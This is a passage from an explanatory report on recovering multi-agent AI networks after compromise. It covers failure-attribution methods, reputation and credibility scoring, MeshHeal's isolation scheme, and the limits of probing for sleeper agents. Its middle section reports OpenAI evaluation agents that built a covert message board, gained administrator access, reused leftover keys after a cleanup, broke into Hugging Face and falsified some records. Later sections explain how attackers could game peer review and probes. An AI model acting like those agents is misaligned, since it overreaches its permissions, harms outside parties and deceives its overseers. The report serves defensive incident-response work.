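|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built system, longer runs (58) | 72.4% | 31.0% | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Automatically built systems, shorter runs (126) | 72.2% | 58.7% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
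| All (184) | 72.3% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 44.6% |

Liao and colleagues report that EMFA had the best step accuracy on both sets of failures, but their comparison didn't include DuoTrace, which did better on the shorter runs. The two methods also used different language models, so we can't tell from the table which approach is better. Tracing was clearly essential to EMFA. When Liao and colleagues kept only the search for loops, step accuracy on the longer runs fell from 32.8 to 1.7 percent.

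Incomplete logs make it harder to tell which agent caused a failure. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) note that the Who&When dataset records what agents wrote but not what they read. They judged that developers couldn't reliably assign blame from such logs in at least 21 percent of its cases. They collected 220 failures with full records and had an LLM agent search them. It identified the agent at fault in 65.9 percent of cases and the right step in 30.3 percent. Step accuracy fell to 17 percent when the inputs and the description of the system were hidden, and rose to 33.3 percent when the LLM agent could rerun the system from suspected steps.

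The failures in these benchmarks are mostly honest mistakes, whereas an attacker would try to shift the blame. The decisive error may also be the wrong place to start a cleanup. If a later agent was supposed to catch a mistake and missed it, Chen and colleagues blame the later agent. If the purchasing network had a reviewer responsible for verifying safety audits, the reviewer would be at fault under this rule, but the false entry would still be in memory. Some failures also have several causes, and *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) introduces a benchmark that scores methods on finding all of them.

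These methods identify the right step half the time at best, so operators can use them to decide what to investigate first, but not what to delete. If operators repair a step that came after the true source, the source remains, and the agents may read it again during the replay.

### OpenAI's incomplete removal

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face days after OpenAI had shut down and rebuilt the service they were using to communicate. This was a reinfection, the return of malicious behaviour after a removal. The agents were trying to score well on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and no attacker had planted them. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards to measure what its models could do. The following dates come from OpenAI's August technical report.

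| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent that needs a missing file leaves a note for other agents on a shared service for software packages. Others find such notes the next day, and a message board develops. |
| 27 June | A security alert leads responders to an evaluation whose agents are using the message board. On-call staff advise that the run doesn't have to stop. |
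| 5 July | After heavy agent activity makes the service crash, responders discover that agents had gained administrator access. OpenAI takes the service offline, preserves its storage and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume with a rebuilt service and tighter restrictions. |
| 8 July | Agents start a new message board on the rebuilt service. OpenAI had trained their model while the earlier board existed. |
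| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems. |
| 19 July | Agents in a separate run regain administrator access with keys that earlier agents had left behind. After another alert, OpenAI starts stopping the evaluation. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the Hugging Face break-in, blocks the evaluation completely and removes accounts and message stores that the agents had used. |

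OpenAI began stopping the evaluation 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists that alert among several missed warnings. In late May, an internal team had already seen an agent using the message board. OpenAI acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signs could have triggered a faster response. Because the evaluation was only a test, even a modest chance of a serious breach would have justified stopping it.

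The removal on 5 July dealt with the agents' access. OpenAI withdrew a shared credential from new runs and blocked the weakness the agents had used. But the leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet know about the message board or understand its importance. They repaired a compromised service without addressing the agents' reasons for cooperating.

One of those reasons was that some tasks may have been impossible. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The restart gave new agents the same kind of task, and so the same reason to look for help.

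The model's training probably contributed too. OpenAI found that training had sometimes reinforced improvised communication between agents, and it thinks this made a message board a more obvious idea. The size of this effect is unclear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents could see traces of one another's activity on the shared service, so a model without that training might also have thought of using the service to communicate.

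According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), more than 50 agents found the new board within a few hours of its first message. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the records it examined. It relied heavily on AI tools to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. Its investigation did not cover the events of May or OpenAI's response, so the account of the failed removal comes mainly from OpenAI.

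The agents that regained access on 19 July ran on a different model from the agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack. They used a signing key that earlier agents had left in the service's storage. Anyone who has a signing key can create new credentials, so operators have to replace the key as well as revoke the existing credentials.

In the first hours of 20 July, responders shut down six workloads that agents had created, disabled 311 message stores and deleted 22 administrator accounts. OpenAI also began rebuilding the compromised infrastructure, which is safer than deleting items one by one when nobody knows whether they have all been found. It contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials, two of which Hugging Face had already replaced. But rebuilding OpenAI's systems couldn't undo the agents' download of four private code repositories.

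OpenAI could stop all these agents because they were a test fleet that no customers depended on. A hospital or a bank might have to clean up while its agents kept working. An attacker who planned to return would probably also have hidden the leftover keys more carefully, making cleanup harder.

### When the model itself has learned the behaviour

Deleting files and replacing keys doesn't change what a model has learned. When OpenAI reviewed the training behind the main model in the incident, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common. Training had sometimes rewarded agents for succeeding by unauthorised means. A new agent running on that model could inherit the behaviour, like a replica of a backdoored agent.

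The dependency graph therefore has to include models. One branch might lead from a contaminated training run to the model it produced, then to later versions and to other models trained on its output. Restoring a checkpoint means returning to a version that predates the contamination and repeating the training, which can be very expensive. It also requires a reliable date for when the contamination began. OpenAI dates the first message on the board to 12 May, but agents had written an unexpected file to the same service on 20 April.

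OpenAI withdrew the models instead. By 23 July, it had locked the models' weights and had reports that all work with the main model's family had stopped. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July, it shut down another version from the same family that was still handling a little traffic.

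## When can an agent, or the whole network, be trusted again?

Before a network returns to normal work, its operators have to decide separately whether to trust its agents, the monitors that judge those agents, and the work the network produced during the attack, because one can be sound while another isn't. In the purchasing network, agent A may be fine once someone has corrected the shared memory, but Supplier K still has the order that resulted from A's shortlist. And if an attacker controlled the monitor that cleared A, the operators can't treat that clearance as evidence that A is safe.

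### Scoring an agent on its record

Beta reputation is a simple way to turn an agent's record into a number:

R = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

Here "good" and "bad" are counts of the agent's past acts. The formula in effect gives every agent one good act and one bad act in advance, so a newcomer starts at 0.5. (The name comes from the beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate. R is its average.)

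An agent with 98 good acts and no bad ones scores 99/100, or 0.99. One betrayal lowers its score to 99/101, or 0.98. It would take 98 betrayals to lower its score to that of a newcomer.

The formula assumes that an agent misbehaves at a steady rate, so one failure in 99 acts counts as weak evidence of a high rate. That assumption suits a faulty agent that makes random errors, but not a sleeper agent, whose first betrayal may mean that its behaviour has changed for good.

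Operators can make the score react faster by counting each bad act several times (a penalty) or by giving old acts less weight (forgetting). The next table compares these rules for an agent that starts with 98 good acts. The penalty counts each bad act as ten. Forgetting multiplies the counts of good and bad acts by 0.9 before adding each new act.

| Rule | Score before any betrayal | Score after one betrayal | Betrayals needed to fall below 0.5 |
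|---|---|---|---|
| Basic formula | 0.99 | 0.98 | 99 |
| Tenfold penalty | 0.99 | 0.90 | 10 |
| Forgetting | 0.92 | 0.83 | 7 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.48 | 1 |

A heavy penalty also hurts honest agents when the monitor makes mistakes. If a monitor wrongly marks 2 percent of an honest agent's acts as bad, the tenfold penalty alone lowers the agent's score to about 0.83 in the long run.

Forgetting old conduct lets both repaired agents and attackers regain trust. With the forgetting rule alone, an agent that betrays the network once in every 20 acts scores between about 0.82 and 0.90, not far below the 0.92 of an agent that never does. DynaTrust's trust score avoids this problem because it has a heavy penalty and no forgetting, but it gives a patient attacker lasting credit for old good conduct.

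A single score also lets an agent earn trust on easy work and use it on dangerous work. An agent that has formatted 98 reports correctly has shown very little about how it handles payments. With separate scores, it would have 0.99 for reports and 0.5 for payments. But each score then rests on less evidence, and the score alone doesn't show how much. An agent with 50 good acts and 50 bad ones scores 0.5, the same as an agent with no history.

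### Coming back under a new name

An agent whose score is below 0.5 can raise it by leaving and rejoining under a new identity. For example, an agent with 10 good acts and 30 bad ones scores 0.26, but would score 0.5 if it rejoined. People can do this on websites too, but it is especially easy for an attacker who can start another copy of an agent with a new key in seconds.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models players who interact repeatedly with different partners and can change their names for free. If everyone trusted newcomers fully, a player could cheat, change names and cheat again. Players can prevent this by treating newcomers badly until they have built up a record, because a cheat who changes names then has to go through the same treatment again. Honest newcomers are treated badly too, but Friedman and Resnick show that no other arrangement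 achieves substantially more cooperation while names remain free.

The penalty deters cheating only if starting over under a new name costs an attacker more than cheating gains. Suppose a new agent must complete 20 harmless tasks before it is allowed to issue refunds, and this costs the attacker $10 in computing. If one false refund is worth $5,000, the attacker will accept that cost. Limiting new agents to refunds of $50 works better because it reduces what the attacker can gain from each new name.

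Friedman and Resnick also consider charging an entry fee, and issuing names that each person can get only once. A network could approximate such names by attaching reputation to the company or person responsible for an agent, since an owner is harder to replace than a key. But one bad agent would then lower the reputation of every agent its owner runs.

A clean replacement is also a newcomer. If the operators started it themselves, they know it isn't the old agent under another name, so they can drop the part of the newcomer penalty that guards against that. They still need to check that it doesn't have the same fault as the old agent.

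### Surviving a malicious majority, with help

All these scores depend on someone deciding which actions were good. Ebrahimi, Dehghankar and Asudeh (2025), in *An Adversary-Resistant Multi-Agent LLM System via Credibility Scoring*, get that information by grading the team's final answer. Their system keeps suspected agents in the team but gives their answers less weight.

1. Every agent starts with a credibility score of 0.5.
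2. The agents answer a question, usually after exchanging messages. A coordinator, which is another LLM, sees their answers and their scores and writes the final answer.
3. The final answer receives a reward r between −1 and 1, depending on its quality.
4. An LLM judge reads the discussion and estimates how much each agent contributed to the final answer. The agents don't see these estimates, which makes them harder to game.
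5. The system multiplies each agent's credibility by 1 + ηcr, where c is the agent's contribution and η is the learning rate, which controls how fast scores change.

If η is 0.5 and the team gives a completely wrong answer, so that r is −1, the score of an agent with a contribution of 0.6 falls from 0.5 to 0.35. With a contribution of 0.1, it falls only to 0.475.

When agents don't communicate, Ebrahimi and colleagues' method can use Shapley values instead of the judge. An agent's Shapley value is the average difference its answer makes to the reward, over all the groups of teammates it could join. Shapley values divide credit fairly, but the number of groups doubles with each extra agent. They also become impractical when agents talk to each other, because the system would have to rerun the discussion for every group.

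In the main tests, three of the five agents deliberately introduced subtle errors. On school mathematics, credibility scores raised the accuracy of a randomly connected team using Qwen2.5 7B from 65 to 75.5 percent. A team using the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, arranged in a chain ordered by credibility, improved from 23 to 43 percent. Ebrahimi and colleagues report gains with every model, but their detailed results show that a chain of Mistral 7B agents did 7 points worse on research questions with the scores than without them.

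The rule that a network needs 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors applies to members who have to reach agreement without a trusted party. Ebrahimi and colleagues trust the coordinator, and in their tests a separate model, GPT-4o mini, graded the answers. Three attackers among five agents can outvote the two honest ones, but they have no vote on the grade, so tolerating them doesn't contradict the rule.

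Outside an exam, it is difficult to get a reliable grade after every answer. A team that reviews contracts may learn about a missed clause two years later, or never. If a reliable grade is available immediately, operators can reject bad answers, so the scores matter less. The scores help most when a grade arrives too late to stop one bad answer but soon enough to prevent the next.

The update rule also makes recovery slow. If a repaired agent's credibility has fallen to 0.05 and each good answer raises it by 2 percent, the agent needs 117 good answers to return to 0.5, the score it would start with under a new name.

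A robot swarm may have no one to grade its members. *Robot Swarms Neutralize Harmful Byzantine Robots Using a Blockchain-Based Token Economy* (Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo, 2023) describes a system in which robots must spend tokens to report what they have sensed. The robots maintain a blockchain, and a program on it combines their reports and rewards robots whose reports fit the group's estimate. Robots that send false reports lose their tokens and therefore their influence. The researchers tested the system with up to 24 physical robots and more than 100 simulated ones.

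The token system compares robots with one another, so nobody outside the system has to grade them. It fails if most of the robots lie, because the liars would earn tokens and the honest robots would lose them. A robot also loses tokens if it is the only one with an accurate reading. Tokens can make new identities less useful to an attacker, but only if new identities don't come with free tokens. If every newcomer received ten tokens, an attacker with 100 identities would have 1,000.

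### MeshHeal: isolation with a way back

A network that stops giving an agent work gets no new evidence of whether the agent has recovered. *MeshHeal*, by Chen and colleagues, therefore occasionally sends an isolated agent a real task and has its peers review the result. There is no central monitor. Each agent has information only about its neighbours, and the network reviews every contribution before using it.

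1. A neighbour with the relevant ability scores the contribution from 0 to 1 in three separate calls. The system uses the middle score.
2. If that score is 0.40 or less, or the three scores are almost as far apart as the scale allows, two reviewers examine the work. They score it separately, exchange explanations and score it again. The average of their second scores counts.
3. If the average is 0.40 or less, the reviewers write corrections, and one of them combines these into a replacement. The low score stays on the original agent's record.
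4. The system compares the agent's score with the recent average of its healthy neighbours on the same type of task and the same ability. It averages the agent's last eight shortfalls.
5. It then calculates how unusual that average is:

z = (x − m) / max(m − p, 0.10)

where x is the agent's average shortfall, m is the median shortfall among its healthy neighbours, and p is the shortfall at their 25th percentile. Suppose m is 0 and p is −0.10. An agent that scores 0.15 below its neighbours on average has a z of 1.5, and one that scores 0.25 below them has a z of 2.5.

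These values move agents between three states.

| State | What the agent may do | How it leaves the state |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Ordinary work, with ordinary review | To watched if z is at least 1.2; to isolated after two updates in a row with z of at least 2 |
| Watched | Ordinary work, but two reviewers check everything | To normal if z falls below 1.2; to isolated after two updates in a row with z of at least 2 |
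| Isolated | Only recovery probes, plus relaying messages | To watched after one update with z below 2 |

After every ten tasks, an isolated agent becomes eligible for a recovery probe. It then gets the next suitable task, and two reviewers check its work. Even an excellent result only moves the agent to the watched state, and it needs another good update to return to normal.

Chen and colleagues tested the system with six agents. They degraded two of them by switching them from a strong model, GPT-OSS-120B, to a much weaker one, Llama 3.2 1B. The next table shows the results after the switch, averaged over three sets of exam-style questions.

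| System | Approach | Accuracy | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeshHeal | Peer review, isolation and probes | 83.9% | 51,000 |
| Symphony | Several plans in parallel, then a vote | 80.7% | 115,000 |
| SAC | Three teams that filter and refine answers | 74.6% | 178,000 |
| RAPS | Routing by reputation | 65.3% | 48,000 |
| AgentNet | Routing by past interactions | 55.7% | 43,000 |
| AutoGen | A central manager | 42.4% | 15,000 |

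MeshHeal was 83.1 percent accurate before the switch, so it lost no accuracy. AutoGen scored low partly because one of the degraded agents was the manager, which took part in every task.

A second test, over 630 mathematics tasks, also measured recovery. The experimenters degraded one agent, then another, and later restored both. MeshHeal isolated them after an average of 8.0 and 12.4 tasks. In all five runs, the isolated agents did no ordinary work until they recovered. They returned to normal an average of 46 and 45 tasks after their models were restored. Isolation was about four times as fast as return, which seems sensible when a bad agent does more harm than an absent one.

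MeshHeal's accuracy advantage almost disappeared in this test. From the first failure onwards, it averaged 81.2 percent against Symphony's 80.6, and used less than half as many tokens. After both agents had recovered, Symphony was slightly ahead, with 87.3 percent against 85.7. But Symphony and the other systems never fully isolated the degraded agents.

Chen and colleagues' rule, which compares agents with their neighbours, isolated no healthy agents in these tests, whereas a fixed threshold isolated all four healthy agents with one pair of models. Their rule also isolated every degraded agent in networks of up to 576 agents, a third of them degraded, even when each agent had links to only a few others.

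### Why MeshHeal's results don't cover attackers

Chen and colleagues tested agents that had become worse at their work, not agents that were trying to deceive, and they leave other kinds of failure for future research. The degraded agents were also fairly easy to spot. In an audit, their review scores averaged 0.08, compared with 0.89 for healthy agents.

An attacker could do good work until it had something to gain from misbehaving. Once isolated, it could work out that any task it received was a probe, because isolated agents get no ordinary work. Knowing this doesn't help a degraded agent do better, but a malicious one can do the probe well and wait to be readmitted.

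Malicious agents could also misuse the review system. Two on the same panel could give an honest neighbour low scores or replace its correct answer with a wrong one. Even honest reviewers may make the same mistake as each other if they run on the same model.

Isolation in MeshHeal is also too limited to contain a spy or saboteur. An isolated agent's controller, the software that handles its routing, continues to relay messages for others. All the controllers worked correctly in the tests, but a malicious one could read, change or drop these messages. It could also attract tasks by falsely claiming to be close to an agent with the right ability, because neighbours rely on one another's reports to find the shortest route.

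An operator could adapt the idea by hiding probes among ordinary-looking tasks and stopping the agent from acting as a relay. The staged return would still be useful, since a readmitted attacker would do its first work under close review. Even with these changes, the measured detection and return times would not apply to attackers.

### What 300 clean probes can show

Probation gives limited evidence, even about an agent that isn't trying to deceive. Suppose an agent fails a share p of its tasks, and each probe is an independent, random example of those tasks. The chance that it passes n probes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent and n = 300, that chance is about 5 percent, so passing all 300 shows only that the agent's failure rate is below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

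The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean probes, so bringing it down to 0.1 percent takes about 3,000 probes. At MeshHeal's rate of one probe every ten tasks, even 300 probes would take about 3,000 tasks.

A limit of 1 percent may still be too high. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day could fail ten of them and stay within it. This might be acceptable for draft emails that someone will read, but not for bank transfers.

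MeshHeal readmits agents after about 45 tasks, which leaves time for only four or five probes. If an agent passed five probes in a row, we could conclude only that its failure rate is probably below about 45 percent. MeshHeal can readmit agents on so little evidence because it uses graded scores rather than just passes and failures, and because it keeps reviewing agents afterwards. A network that stopped checking readmitted agents would need far more evidence before readmitting them.

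When testing for a sleeper agent, the content of the probes matters more than their number. Suppose a refund agent's hidden behaviour starts only when a request exceeds $10,000, and every probe is a request for less than $100. The agent will pass however many probes it is given, and its record will provide no evidence of how it handles the larger requests.

Random probes from the full range of work are unlikely to expose a sleeper agent if its trigger is rare. If the trigger appears in one task in 10,000, 300 probes have only a 3 percent chance of including it. An operator who initially thought the agent had a 50 percent chance of being a sleeper should still put that chance at just over 49 percent after 300 clean results.

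Operators can add probes for triggers they suspect, such as large payments or particular suppliers, but they can't test every possible phrase or date. Evidence about the cause is more useful. If the agent stops misbehaving when they remove only one poisoned memory entry, they have a reason to expect the repair to last. If they can't find the cause, replacing the model, instructions and memory may be safer than extending the probation.

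Operators can also restore an agent's permissions one at a time. The refund agent might first write drafts that a person approves, then issue refunds of up to $50, and later handle larger ones. Each limit caps the loss if the operators are wrong to trust the agent. But handling $50 refunds properly doesn't show that it will do the same with $10,000 refunds, so a person may have to keep approving the largest ones indefinitely.

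### Testing the monitors first

Operators need to check the monitors before they check the agents. They can compare a monitor's software and settings with a trusted copy, replace its keys, and look for unexplained gaps in its logs. The settings matter because an attacker may be able to disable a monitor just by raising its alarm threshold.

They can then feed the monitor a mixture of planted attacks and normal work. If it catches all of 100 planted attacks, its miss rate for attacks like those is below about 3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. As with sleeper agents, the result doesn't extend to attacks the test left out. The normal work shows how often the monitor wrongly flags honest agents, which matters as much as the miss rate after a removal, when the network may be short of members.

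In a system that uses peer review, a removed agent may also have been a monitor, so its reviews of other agents may be unreliable. In MeshHeal's tests, the degraded agents also used the weaker model when they reviewed others. An operator should therefore discard the scores a removed agent gave from the suspected date of its compromise onward, and recalculate its neighbours' reputations without them.

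The ten voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026 include such checks. The fourth is to validate and secure monitors, and the seventh is to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. The seventh would have been useful in July, when OpenAI's agents built a new message board a day after their evaluations restarted.

The agencies' advice on preparation suggests what a safer restart might involve. They recommend using new infrastructure for each run where possible, so that the next agents inherit less. They also advise developers to find and restrict the places where agents could store something that survives a restart, and to assume that agents will often find and exploit errors in the set-up. Before developers rely on the controls, both humans and AI systems should try to defeat them.

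*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) says the practices also call for tamper-resistant logs and a root-cause analysis. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the practices call for executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. This could help when the team that wants to resume work also judges whether it is safe.

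Johnson also writes that the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. The passage he quotes is about testing controls rather than monitoring agents, so it supports this less than his summary suggests. But the concern is real, since leading developers rely almost entirely on AI systems to monitor their models during testing, according to METR's president, Chris Painter. He told Congress in October that they do this because there is too much data for people to read.

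### What the October practices leave out

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, rather than, for example, a company with a planted agent in its customer-service network. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (Hale, 2026) adds that they are especially relevant to unreleased models or models that developers have tested with reduced safeguards. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to organisations that deploy such agents.

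Most embedded malicious agents also fall outside the document's central definition. A "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions that break its operator's rules or security measures. The agencies count actions as instructed if they result from a hostile instruction in something the agent read or from a backdoor someone deliberately put in its model, and they don't treat such actions as the primary cause of a control incident. The definition therefore covers agents that pursue unsanctioned aims of their own, but not planted agents, infected agents or deliberately created sleeper agents.

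Hoefer defends distinguishing between an agent being tricked and an agent crossing a boundary unprompted, because the two events are very different. The distinction is useful for research into why models misbehave. Attacks also have their own guidance, because the agencies distinguish control incidents from ordinary cybersecurity incidents, which target computer systems or information.

The distinction is less helpful when deciding whether to restart a network. Investigators may not know for weeks whether an agent acted on its own, followed a hidden instruction or had a backdoor, and the monitors and containment need checking in each case. Operators would be sensible to apply the fourth and seventh practices after an attack too, even though the definition doesn't cover attacks.

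Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, criticises NIST's practices for leaving victims dangerously exposed. Under the practices, developers should coordinate with affected parties and set up channels for outsiders to report incidents, but compliance is voluntary, so victims can't insist on either.

Outsiders may not learn that a system was restarted after an incident. In *AI Goes Off Script*, Fischer and Presta (2026) note that no US federal law clearly requires companies to report agent breakouts. OpenAI waited a month after discovering that one of its agents had breached an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics, then emailed a general public inbox. State laws require reports of some serious incidents, but Fischer and Presta write that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in those laws.

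GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* similarly criticizes the reporting rules because they don't reliably lead to independent investigations. California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. Companies also have a reason to say little, because, as Hoefer points out, a candid report about what failed and when engineers knew could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it helps other developers.

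The October practices recommend independent outside auditors, who could check a company's reasons for restarting without making every detail public. Johnson reports that critics already think Anthropic and OpenAI depend too much on a few small research organisations, including METR, for this kind of work, and want more established cybersecurity firms involved. Such firms have more experience of investigating break-ins, though perhaps less of working out why a model misbehaved.

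### Trusting the work itself

Operators can sometimes trust a result without trusting the agent that produced it. If a suspect agent writes a mathematical proof and a reliable proof checker accepts it, the agent's reputation doesn't matter. Software tests offer weaker assurance, because code can pass every test and still contain a hidden weakness. A supplier recommendation may have no automatic check, so someone has to look at the supplier's audit certificate.

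Clearing an agent doesn't clear its earlier work, so operators also need to review anything from the period of the attack that they haven't already traced and repaired.

Checking every record the network produced during the attack may be impractical. Suppose there are 2,000 records, and operators check 300 chosen at random. If all 300 are correct, up to about 18 of the other 1,700 could still be bad, at 95 percent confidence. An attacker would probably have chosen which records to change, so those 18 could do more harm than random errors, which might be harmless. The operators would do better to check every payment, access change and safety record first, then sample the rest at random.
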